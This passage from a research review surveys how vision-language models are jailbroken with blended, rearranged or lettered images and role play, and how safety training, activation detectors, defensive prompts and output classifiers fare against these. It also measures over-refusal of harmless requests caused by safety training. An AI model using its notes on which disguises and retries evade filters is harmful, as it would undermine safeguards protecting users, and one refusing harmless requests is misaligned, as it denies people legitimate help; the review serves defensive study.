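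They then tested each copy on 50 new requests per format. The table gives attack success rates in percent, so each request accounts for two percentage points.

| Test images | Original model | Trained on regular lettering | Trained on irregular lettering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular lettering | 48 | 2 | 8 |
| Irregular lettering | 60 | 26 | 4 |
| Rearranged pictures | 50 | 32 | 30 |

Each copy gave harmful answers to only one or two test requests in the format it was trained on. None of the test requests had appeared in training, so the copies had done more than memorize the 500 training requests. A few hundred examples in a format are apparently enough to restore refusals in that format.

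The figures of 26% and 8% show how far the training carried over to the other kind of lettering. The first copy did not learn to refuse every request written inside an image, since irregular lettering still succeeded on 13 requests, compared with one for regular lettering. Training on irregular lettering transferred better, probably because it covers a wider range of appearances, including one close to regular lettering. This difference is only suggestive, because it rests on 13 successes against four and the starting rates were different.

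Rearranged pictures still succeeded on 16 requests with one copy and 15 with the other, down from 25. The lettering a copy had trained on made almost no difference, which suggests that the training had made the model slightly more likely to refuse in general. Some of the drop could also be due to chance. These requests came from a different benchmark, MM-SafetyBench, so both the topics and the transformation were new, and the pilot can't show which one limited the transfer.

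A third copy of the model, trained on the same requests as ordinary text, would have shown how much of the improvement came from the images and how much from 500 extra refusals. The results table also omits harmless questions in the same lettering, such as one about a photographed handwritten recipe. The researchers describe the experiment as preliminary, and it covers only one model. It included no blended images, so it is only indirect evidence about image mixup.

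### What published image safety data contains

The harmless examples in the pilot came from VLGuard, which *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) introduced as the first public safety dataset for vision-language models. VLGuard's pictures come from existing collections of privacy-sensitive photographs, hateful memes, harmful political memes, harmful objects and bad advertisements. GPT-4 wrote the instructions and responses. Each safe picture has one safe and one unsafe instruction, so a model can't learn the right response from the picture alone.

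Each unsafe picture has only one instruction, which explains what makes the picture unsafe, according to *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025). The data therefore seems to lack harmless questions about harmful pictures, such as a historian's question about a propaganda poster. A model trained on it could learn to refuse whenever it sees a harmful picture.

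Another dataset, MIS, contains requests in which the harm depends on two pictures together, just as a suitcase and a beach might suggest a holiday only when combined. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) describes about 4,000 training examples and 2,185 test examples. Each test example combines two images with a neutral question. An image generator produced some of the test images, and the rest came from existing datasets.

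Based on these descriptions, the pictures in both datasets vary far more in what they show than in how they look. Neither description includes blended or rearranged pictures. A developer who trained a model on both datasets would still be relying on its refusals to transfer to images altered by mixup.

The evidence on that transfer is mixed. The safety-trained LLaVA model in the rearrangement study still gave some harmful answers when the pictures were shuffled. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) reports that standard perturbed images stopped working on models whose image encoder had also been trained on MIS, while a stronger attack still worked. But the standard images had been optimised against a different version of the model, so any substantial change to the encoder might have made them fail.

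Adding pictures to the data doesn't guarantee that the model bases its refusals on them, either. *Safety Mirage* (2025) found that safety-trained vision-language models often tie refusal to particular words in the question. Changing one word could bypass the refusal or make the model refuse a harmless question. This is the same wording rule as in the book-club example, although the model here also has a picture to use. The paper proposes machine unlearning, which trains a model to lose harmful knowledge rather than to refuse requests for it, and reports that this reduced both problems.

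### Counting the cases

A developer could respond by adding every known transformation to the data. Suppose there are ten, such as rotation, blur and blending, and each can be present or absent. The number of ways to combine at least one of them is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{10}\binom{10}{k}=2^{10}-1=1{,}023.$$

Of the 1,023 combinations, only ten use a single transformation, and 45 use a pair. An eleventh transformation would raise the total to 2,047. Covering thirteen topics and ten languages would turn the 1,023 combinations into 132,990 cases. Even without topics or languages, the developer would need 511,500 examples to match the pilot's 500 per combination, plus harmless examples of each combination. If each of the ten transformations came in three strengths, there would be $4^{10}-1$ combinations, or just over a million.

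These totals overstate the work needed. Many combinations would make a picture unreadable and so pose little danger. Training on one case can also protect against others, as training on irregular lettering did against regular lettering. And a program can alter pictures in bulk, so half a million examples is not an unreasonable number.

But an attacker needs only one uncovered combination, and a developer who covered 99% of the 1,023 would still leave about ten. Defences that hold against individual attacks can also fail when someone combines those attacks, as Shida and colleagues found with text. The list also includes only the transformations that somebody thought of.

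The underlying request is the same in all these cases. A question about repairing a bicycle does not change when the photograph is blurred or cut into blocks. A model that based its decision on the request would need few examples of each transformation, perhaps none. If it instead learned a separate rule for each appearance, every combination missing from the training data could be a new gap. Adding cases is therefore worthwhile mainly to the extent that it teaches the model to base its decision on the request, and the 30% to 32% left on rearranged pictures suggests that 500 examples of lettering did little to teach this.

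### Training a model to ignore the disguise

Consistency training tries to teach the shared rule more directly. The developer takes a request that the model already refuses, disguises it, and trains the model to respond as it did to the plain version, so nobody has to write a new answer. The book-club assistant, for example, would learn to give its usual reply to "Tell me the ending of this novel" when the question appears inside a made-up scene. The idea has a precedent in computer vision, where researchers train networks to produce similar activations for rotated copies of a picture.

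*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of consistency training on text models. In output training, the model learns to answer a disguised request with its own reply to the plain request. In activation training, it learns to bring its internal activations for the disguised request close to those for the plain one, over the closing text that both share. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, output training reduced the attack success rate on one set of requests from 67.8% to 2.9%. Averaged over two sets, the rate was 5.7% after output training and 38.1% after activation training.

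They also applied DPO to the same pairs, with the reply to the plain request as the preferred answer and the reply to the disguised request as the dispreferred one. DPO often stopped at least as many attacks as output training, so preference tuning can close this gap if its comparisons include disguised requests. However, it made the models refuse harmless requests more often than output training did.

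Output training can apparently teach a model to give the same answer to both versions of a prompt without making it process them alike. In an experiment on a small Gemma model, the researchers added a user's mistaken opinion to a question instead of disguising a harmful request. As output training continued, the activations for the two versions moved further apart. A restored refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned what the disguises have in common.

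Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that imitating a fixed set of replies encourages a model to memorise the surface of the training requests. In their method, the model learns from answers that it writes during training. They start with two identical copies. The student receives the disguised request $\tilde{x}$ and writes an answer $y$. The teacher, whose weights stay fixed, receives the plain request $x$ and calculates how probable each token of the student's answer is. The gap at token $t$ is

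$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde{x})-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid y_{<t},x),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point. Suppose the student gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8 as its opening word and the teacher gives it 0.01. The gap is $\log 80$, or about 4.4, and training makes "Sure" less likely. If the student writes "Sorry" with a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the gap is about −2.2, and training makes "Sorry" more likely.

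The gaps, summed over each answer and averaged over the student's answers, equal the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two copies. The drift penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same form, but it compares models that receive the same prompt. Here the student learns to ignore the difference between the two copies' prompts.

Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful requests rewritten as role play and tested them on 100 others in the same format. They also ran an adaptive attack using another language model, which they trained separately against each target. It had up to 40 tries at each of 83 requests. The figures below are percentages. "Offline" means imitating fixed replies, as in output training.

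| Model | Consistency training | Success, fixed role play | Success, adaptive attack | Mathematics correct | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none | 31.6 | 95 | 89.2 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | offline | 0.0 | 16.9 | 87.6 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | on-policy | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.6 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 37.8 | 100 | 80.8 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | offline | 4.1 | 12.0 | 57.4 | 76.9 |
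| Qwen3-8B | on-policy | 0.0 | 1.2 | 59.2 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | none | 36.2 | 94 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | offline | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.8 | 10.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | on-policy | 1.1 | 0.0 | 88.4 | 62.1 |

These figures come from the paper's full results tables, because its abstract, introduction and main text give conflicting numbers for the offline method under adaptive attack. On the two Qwen models, on-policy training clearly did better than the offline method against that attack. The offline method's 0.0% on gpt-oss-20b means little, because after training the model could hardly solve a mathematics problem and was too impaired to help with any request, harmful or not.

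Some losses were also large with on-policy training. Qwen3-8B's scores fell by about 22 points on mathematics and 19 on graduate-level science questions, and Qwen3-4B's score fell by about 16 on instruction following.

The test used new requests in a familiar format, so it shows that the training carried over to new subjects but does not test new transformations. The adaptive attacker could invent new scenes, but it worked from examples in the same role-play style. It also learned only from its own scores, and a refusal scored zero. Against a model that refused nearly everything, it may have had too little to learn from, so the lowest rates may partly reflect a weak attacker.

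A harder test would be to train on some disguises and measure success on others, as the Qwen2.5-VL pilot did with rearranged pictures. Irpan and colleagues evaluated on both familiar and unfamiliar disguises, but their headline rates combine the two. Both studies used only text.

With images, people would still have to choose the transformations, so consistency training reduces the work for each of the 1,023 cases but not the number of cases. They would also have to decide which changes are irrelevant. Rotating a photograph rarely changes what the user is asking, but changing the tense of a request can, and a user who combines two pictures may want to discuss both. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to ignore irrelevant information might learn to ignore too much.

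### The cost in refused harmless requests

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 75.5% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones after output training, and 75.7% after output and activation training together. After activation training alone, which stopped far fewer attacks than output training, it answered 88.3%. Irpan and colleagues expect that mixing in harmless examples would reduce these refusals, but left them out to compare the methods in isolation.

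These rates come from 191 requests chosen because they look harmful, so an ordinary user would see lower rates. If one harmless request in a hundred looked like these, output training would produce about 245 wrongful refusals per 100,000 harmless requests, and activation training about 117. These refusals would mostly affect people whose work involves alarming subjects, such as nurses asking about overdoses.

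Han and colleagues measured over-refusal in a related experiment, in which they trained three models to volunteer safety warnings. On a score that rewards suitable answers to harmless questions, Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 0.89 to 0.81, while the other two models stayed at or above their starting level. These were not the models trained on role play, so the result is weak evidence of how much over-refusal comes from training models to resist disguised requests. Such training can increase over-refusal sharply, as it did in the past-tense repair to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

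Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, try to reduce the cost by changing how a model reasons. They argue that safety-trained models often use their reasoning to justify a decision they have already made. A model that avoids thinking about a harmful reading of an ambiguous request can't work out whether that reading is the right one. They therefore reward the model for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and for giving a safe answer at the end:

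$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_h}\big[r_h(z)+r_s(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal{D}_i}\big[r_i(y';x')\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_h$ is a set of harmful requests and $\mathcal{D}_i$ a set of harmless ones. The reward $r_h$ rises with the harmfulness of the reasoning $z$, up to a cap, and $r_s$ rises with the safety of the answer $y$. For a harmless request $x'$, $r_i$ rewards a helpful answer $y'$. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, as in preference tuning.

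When Kim and Kumar applied the sum of the two rewards to the whole output, the reasoning became steadily more harmful, even for harmless requests, and the answers to those requests became less helpful. They then applied $r_h$ only to the reasoning tokens and $r_s$ only to the answer tokens. This limited how harmful the reasoning became, and the answers stayed safe.

Kim and Kumar tested the resulting model, SEAR-1.5B, on two automated attacks and three sets of harmless but alarming-looking requests. Its combined score for safety and compliance was 0.930. The same starting model scored 0.892 when rewarded only for the safety of its answers and 0.910 when the combined reward applied to the whole output. TARS-7B, an earlier safety-trained model more than four times as large, scored 0.909. They averaged the weights of four training runs for SEAR and for both alternative reward schemes, so a lucky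 run is less likely to explain the gap.

The combined score is a quadratic mean, $\sqrt{(s^2+c^2)/2}$, where $s$ is the share of attacks the model resists and $c$ is the share of harmless requests it answers. A model that refused everything ($s=1$, $c=0$) would still score 0.71. The measure also favours models with uneven results, since a model with 100% safety and 80% compliance scores 0.906, while one with 90% for each scores 0.900. The improvement from 0.892 to 0.930 therefore doesn't show how much over-refusal changed.

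A drawback of the method is that the model's reasoning can contain harmful material that its final answer leaves out. Kim and Kumar judge the model by its final answer, but a service that showed users the reasoning could give them that material.

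## Detecting harmful inputs that safety training missed

A developer who can't train a model to refuse every disguised request can add a separate check that screens the request before the model answers, reads the model's activations as it processes the request, or screens the finished answer. Such a check can work even when the model doesn't refuse, as long as some sign of harm is still detectable. GPT-4V's fairly high maliciousness ratings for blended pictures suggest that some signs remain detectable after blending.

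### Reading harm from a model's activations

*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) looks for such signs in three open models. Its detector has two parts, both trained without any disguised requests.

The first part is a set of linear classifiers, one for each layer of the model. The classifier for layer $l$ takes the activations $e_l$ at the last token of the input and calculates

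$$C_l(e_l)=\sigma(w_l\cdot e_l+b_l),$$

where training sets the weights $w_l$ and the number $b_l$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The result estimates, from that layer alone, the probability that the input is harmful. The researchers trained the classifiers on 100 openly harmful requests and 100 safe questions, each with a matching picture from an image generator. They then kept only the layers whose classifiers reached 90% accuracy on another 100 pairs.

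A model with 32 layers therefore produces a list $S$ of up to 32 probabilities for each input. The second part of the detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses the list into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. The researchers trained it on 320 safe inputs, so it reconstructs lists typical of safe inputs well and other lists badly. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error

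$$\delta=\lVert\hat{S}-S\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat{S}$ is the reconstructed list. Suppose a model has three layers and a safe input gives the list (0.1, 0.1, 0.2). If the autoencoder returns (0.1, 0.2, 0.2), the score is 0.01. A disguised request might give (0.5, 0.7, 0.6), and if the autoencoder returns (0.2, 0.3, 0.2), the score is 0.41. A threshold of 0.25 would flag only the second input.

The researchers compared 400 safe inputs from MM-Vet2, a general set of questions about images, with inputs from six attacks. One attack was Jeong and colleagues' image-mixing method, applied to requests from MM-SafetyBench. The table gives each detector's AUROC on those mixed images.

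| Detector | What it uses | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCheck | inputs and outputs | 0.491 | 0.518 | 0.535 |
| JailGuard | inputs and outputs | 0.539 | 0.537 | 0.621 |
| CIDER | inputs and outputs | 0.671 | 0.620 | 0.731 |
| GradSafe | gradients | 0.663 | 0.890 | 0.356 |
| HiddenDetect | activations | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.758 |
| Liang and colleagues | activations | 0.967 | 0.989 | 0.968 |

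The new detector did best on all three models, and results on a larger set of more than 1,600 mixed images were nearly the same. GradSafe scored 0.890 on Qwen2.5-VL but only 0.356 on CogVLM, which is worse than guessing, so a method that works on one model can fail on another.

JailGuard makes eight altered copies of an input, has the model answer each one, and flags the input if the answers differ widely. This can work only if the alterations break the attack in some copies and not in others. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) reports that this often failed on Qwen2.5-VL because the model refused some attacks nearly every time and repeatedly let others through, so the answers agreed in both cases. JailGuard may miss blended pictures for the same reason, since GPT-4V's refusals fell at every blending ratio that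 Jeong and colleagues tried. Rotating a picture also changed Qwen2.5-VL's answers to some harmless questions, which caused false alarms. JailGuard took 15 to 21 seconds per input, compared with 0.25 to 0.62 seconds for the detector proposed in the 2025 paper.

### Between safe and openly harmful

Liang and colleagues also plotted the average harm probability at each layer. Disguised requests scored clearly above safe inputs but below openly harmful ones. The researchers conclude that these attacks change the model's output but leave traces in its intermediate layers.

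This resembles GPT-4V's ratings, in which blending lowered maliciousness without removing it. Both the ratings and the curves are averages, so they don't show how individual blends scored. At any single layer, the range of scores for mixed images overlapped considerably with the range for safe inputs, so the detector needs the autoencoder. The researchers measured this overlap at about 62% on LLaVA and CogVLM, the highest of the six attacks on both models. When they replaced the autoencoder with a separate threshold for each layer, the average AUROC over all six attacks fell from 0.97–0.98 to 0.86–0.88.

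It is also unclear whether the classifiers detect harm or an upcoming refusal. Liang and colleagues read the activations at the last token, where *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found mainly signs of refusal in text models. They trained the classifiers on openly harmful requests, which an aligned model usually refuses, and safe questions, which it usually answers. A classifier could separate the two groups by either signal. A middling score for a blended picture might then mean that the model had become less likely to refuse, which is already known from its answers.

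The classifiers could also go wrong in a simpler way, by learning to separate requests for instructions from questions about a scene. The safe training questions came from GQA, a set of questions about what a picture shows, such as whether a vehicle is tall, while the harmful ones asked for help with something dangerous. A classifier that learned this difference would flag the disguised requests if they also asked for instructions, without detecting any harm. Using a different source of harmful requests changed the AUROC on mixed images by less than 0.003, but the safe questions still came from GQA, so this does not rule the explanation out. Harmless requests for instructions, such as how to repair the bicycle in a photograph, would make a better test.

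### Harmful or merely unfamiliar

An autoencoder trained only on safe inputs flags whatever differs from them, which could include harmless inputs on unfamiliar subjects. Liang and colleagues tested for this with questions on art, computer science and mathematics from a university-level benchmark. On LLaVA, their average anomaly scores were 0.03, 0.10 and 0.11, respectively. The MM-Vet2 questions averaged 0.10, and every attack averaged at least 0.48. The detector therefore appears not to flag a question just because its subject is new.

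The experiments did not include harmless blended images. A double exposure of a teapot and a bicycle, with a question about how to repair both, has the same odd appearance and form of question as an attack, but no harmful content. If these images scored as high as the harmful blends, the detector would be responding to blending. It would still catch the attack, but it would also block every innocent composite picture, and its scores would not be evidence that the model had recognised harm.

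The choice of safe inputs also strongly affects the reported accuracy. An October 2025 version of the paper, *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, took the safe inputs for its main test from SEED-Bench, another set of image questions. The AUROC on mixed images was between 0.9997 and 0.9999, and even JailGuard reached 0.70 to 0.79. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of safe inputs, the detector caught 99.8% of the mixed images on LLaVA. In the current version, with MM-Vet2 as the safe set, it caught 44.3%. The SEED-Bench questions probably resembled the training questions more closely than the MM-Vet2 questions did, since the autoencoder reconstructed them with about a tenth of the error.

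Performance fell far more for JailDAM, an earlier detector that also learns only from safe inputs, when the test included harmless inputs from new sources. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* added harmless data of kinds that JailDAM had not seen, including questions about medical scans. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.95 to 0.57. Part of that drop could come from the larger number of safe inputs, which gives a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. But AUROC, which does not depend on the number of safe inputs, also fell from 0.91 to 0.71, so JailDAM was worse at telling attacks from the new harmless data.

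The researchers' solution is to measure an input's distance from known harmful examples as well as from safe ones:

$$s(x)=d_{\text{safe}}(x)-d_{\text{harmful}}(x)$$

Here $d_{\text{safe}}(x)$ is the distance from the input $x$ to the nearest group of safe examples, and $d_{\text{harmful}}(x)$ is the distance to the nearest harmful group. Both distances are computed from the model's activations at a middle layer. A medical scan might be 9 units from the safe examples and 12 from the harmful ones. A detector that used only the distance to the safe examples might flag it, but the score is 9 − 12 = −3, which suggests the input is safe. A disguised attack that was also 9 units from the safe examples but only 4 from the harmful ones would score 9 − 4 = 5.

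Adding harmful examples to JailDAM raised its AUROC from 0.79 to 0.92 on a mixed set of text and image requests. The share of attacks it caught rose from 70.6% to 93.4%, but its false-alarm rate fell only from 27.1% to 24.4%. Most of the gain came from catching more attacks, although the researchers had mainly criticized such detectors for flagging harmless inputs. Their own detectors, which use activations, did better. The one with the fewest false alarms on LLaVA caught 94.1% of attacks and flagged 10.1% of safe inputs.

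These detectors also depend on which attacks their training data covers. They did well on one type of attack that the researchers had held out of training, but failed on conversations in which harmful intent emerges gradually over several turns. Five to ten training examples greatly improved detection, so covering a new kind of attack takes little data once somebody has noticed it.

Training on harmful examples doesn't always help either. When Liang and colleagues added openly harmful requests to their autoencoder's training data, its AUROC on mixed images fell for all three models, including from 0.989 to 0.900 on Qwen2.5-VL. The autoencoder probably learned to detect the pattern of an undisguised request, which mixing had weakened.

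*False Sense of Security* (2025) found a much worse failure in text detectors that, like the layer classifiers, use a model's activations. Their accuracy was above 98% on inputs like those in training, but fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on inputs from other sources. The paper attributes this to superficial patterns in the training data. A drop of 99 points leaves a detector wrong about nearly every input, which could happen if it labelled a whole set of harmful requests safe. Liang and colleagues required 90% accuracy of each layer, but measured it on data from the same sources as their training data, so it is weak evidence that the classifiers had learned to recognise harm. Their results on attacks absent from the training data are better evidence, but only for the kinds of safe input in the test.

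### Why most alarms would be false

In these tests, roughly half of the inputs are attacks. On a public service, attacks are likely to be a tiny fraction, and this changes what an alarm means. Let $\pi$ be the share of requests that are attacks, TPR the share of attacks that the detector flags, and FPR the share of safe requests that it flags. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\cdot\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

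Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector flags 95% of attacks and 1% of safe requests. In a million requests, it flags 95 of the 100 attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 safe requests, so 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are correct. In a test with equal numbers of attacks and safe requests, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

The next table applies the formula to some of the measured rates, still assuming one attack in 10,000 requests. The last row shows a hypothetical detector with far fewer false alarms.

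| Detector | Attacks caught | Safe requests flagged | False alarms per million requests | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, mixed images, Qwen2.5-VL | 81.5% | 1% | 9,999 | 0.81% |
| Liang and colleagues, mixed images, CogVLM | 76.7% | 1% | 9,999 | 0.76% |
| Liang and colleagues, mixed images, LLaVA | 44.3% | 1% | 9,999 | 0.44% |
| Contrastive detector, all attacks, LLaVA | 94.1% | 10.1% | 100,990 | 0.09% |
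| Hypothetical | 95% | 0.01% | 100 | 49% |

For about half of its alarms to be correct, a detector could flag no more than about one safe request in 10,000. The tests described here are too small to confirm such a rate. A developer could be 95% confident that a detector's false alarm rate was below 0.01% only after it had processed about 30,000 safe inputs without a false alarm. The main test by Liang and colleagues had 400 safe inputs, so a rate of 1% means four false alarms.

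The figure of one in 10,000 is an assumption. If one request in 100 were an attack, the detector that catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless requests would be right about half the time when it flagged a request. A developer could screen only the accounts or subjects where attacks are more common, but this would miss attacks elsewhere.

AUROC is a poor guide to performance at such low false-alarm rates because it averages over all thresholds. The clearest example is MML, an attack that hides a harmful request in a visual puzzle. Liang and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.965 on MML with LLaVA, almost the same as for mixed images. But with false alarms held to 1%, the detector caught no MML attacks on any of the three models. The attacks all received similar scores, averaging 0.48 on LLaVA, and a few percent of safe inputs scored higher. One of those safe inputs was a request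 to write code that reproduces a figure.

The contrastive detectors' best average AUROC, 0.986, does not rule out the same problem. If 1.4% of safe inputs scored above every attack and the rest scored below every attack, the AUROC would be 0.986, but a detector limited to a 1% false alarm rate would catch no attacks. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* suggests that a high AUROC implies good detection under a strict limit on false alarms. That may be true of its detectors, but confirming it requires measuring their detection rate at that limit.

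Low precision matters less if an alarm triggers a second check instead of a refusal. Suppose the second check also catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of safe requests, and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's. About 90 attacks and 100 safe requests per million would then fail both checks, so 47% of the final alarms would be correct. The second check could be slow and use a lot of compute, since it would run on only about 1% of requests. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because both detectors may well flag the same harmless double exposure as unusual.

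Activation detectors suit the first stage because they add little processing time. The contrastive detectors added 4.0% to 5.5% to the time LLaVA took to process an input before generating an answer. The detectors need access to the model's activations, so developers can run them on their own models, but outsiders cannot test them on a commercial service. Liang and colleagues did not test the detectors against attackers who deliberately try to change the activations, which they list as a limitation.

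### Telling the model to look for harm

A defensive prompt is a standing instruction for a model to check for harmful content and refuse it. It needs no training and no access to activations. Jeong and colleagues tested a fixed prompt on GPT-4V that told it to examine text and pictures carefully and reject anything dangerous. Among the explosives requests, the attack success rate of blended pictures fell from 63% to 60%, a difference of one request out of 30. The rate for FigStep-Pro fell from 23% to 13%.

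The fixed prompt had more effect than the change in success rate would imply. The average harmfulness of the worst answers to blended pictures fell from 7.1 to 4.3 out of 10. If the chance of a harmful answer fell from 10% to 5% on each of 45 independent tries, the success rate would fall only from 99% to 90%. The prompt could therefore have made GPT-4V noticeably safer in ordinary use while barely changing the success rate.

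*Supplementary Material for Playing the Fool* reports results, in percent, from a separate test that used AdaShield, which chooses a defensive prompt to suit each request. The requests were the physical-harm ones from MM-SafetyBench.

| Input | Success, no defence | Success, AdaShield | Refused, no defence | Refused, AdaShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 45 | 13 | 19 | 71 |
| FigStep | 35 | 3 | 58 | 94 |
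| FigStep-Pro | 48 | 10 | 35 | 90 |
| HADES | 23 | 0 | 58 | 94 |
| Blended picture | 84 | 58 | 3 | 29 |

If there were 31 requests, as the percentages suggest, AdaShield stopped 10 of the 14 attacks that had succeeded with original pictures, but only 8 of the 26 that had succeeded with blended ones. The adaptive prompt appears to work better than the fixed one, but the two tests used different requests, so the figures don't show how much better.

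Jeong and colleagues think that the defence, a reminder to refuse harmful requests, often fails on blended pictures because the pictures are ambiguous. The many remaining failures fit this account, since a reminder can help only if the model detects the harm. But GPT-4V refused about a quarter of the requests only after the reminder was added, which shows that it could detect harm in those blended pictures but had not acted on it without the reminder. The results therefore fit a mixture of the two explanations better than either alone.

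The table includes no harmless requests. A prompt that raises refusals of harmful pictures from 19% to 71% may well raise refusals of harmless ones too, and a developer would need to know by how much before using the prompt.

### Screening requests and answers

A service can also run a separate classifier on the request, the answer or both. A classifier that reads only the request can miss a disguise unlike its training data, much as the model it protects can. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) tested eight external defences against text jailbreaks on eight language models. Prompt-Guard, a small input classifier, cut the average success rate to zero for nearly all the attacks that start from existing text. Two attacks that don't start from existing text, DrAttack and TAP, still succeeded at rates of 0.55 and 0.59. The paper suggests that these two attacks lack recognisable features that a classifier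 can learn.

Those results are from 2024 and involve research versions of the models with a classifier added. But OpenAI's input filter for o1, a commercial model, similarly missed harmful requests written in the past tense, and o1 itself also failed to refuse them. A second layer of protection helps less when both layers have learned from similar examples.

Checking the answer avoids part of this problem. If someone blends a photo of a bicycle with another picture and asks how to repair the object shown, the answer is still ordinary text about repairing a bicycle, because the blending changes only the input. An output classifier that has never seen a blended picture can still recognise the subject of the answer, so the developer doesn't need to anticipate every transformation. The classifier also doesn't need to flag attacks that the model has already refused.

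But some disguises also hide the harm in the answer. A user can ask for a reply that is encoded or written as part of a story, and it may look harmless to a classifier that isn't given the question. Output screening also requires the service to generate text before checking it. The service can hold back the whole answer until it has been checked, which makes users wait, or check the text as it appears and stop partway, which may let through some harmful material. Running another large language model as the classifier takes extra memory and time.

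*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (Luo and Gowda, 2026) shows that output classifiers can also have coverage gaps. Luo and Gowda trained a simple detector on word frequencies in one small model's answers and tested it on another's. The AUROC was 0.95 between two related Qwen models, but only 0.52 from the smaller Qwen model to Gemma. The detector had learned partly from an answer's subject, not only its harmfulness. A classifier like that could block a nurse's question about overdoses because of the topic. A large language model used as a classifier may generalise much better than this word-frequency detector.

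Their results also illustrate the base-rate problem in answers. For one weakly aligned model, the detector had a moderate AUROC of 0.702, but its precision, averaged over thresholds, was about 0.18. Most of its alarms were therefore false, even though this model produced harmful answers more often than better-aligned models did. Luo and Gowda used simple automatic rules to label harmful answers, so some of the apparent errors may be labeling mistakes.

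Sampling several answers to each request also revealed harmful behaviour that a single answer missed, with most of the gain coming from the first three or so answers. Repeated sampling matters more for testing a model than for protecting a live service, where a filter checks each answer before the user sees it and doesn't need to predict the others.

Repetition still helps an attacker. Suppose an output classifier has a 95% chance of catching each harmful answer, independently of the others, and repeated attempts lead the model to produce ten harmful answers. The chance that at least one gets through is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. A service can reduce this risk by limiting how often a user can retry after an alarm. But if most alarms are false, the limit will mainly affect people who have done nothing wrong, so the false-alarm rate restricts this defence too.
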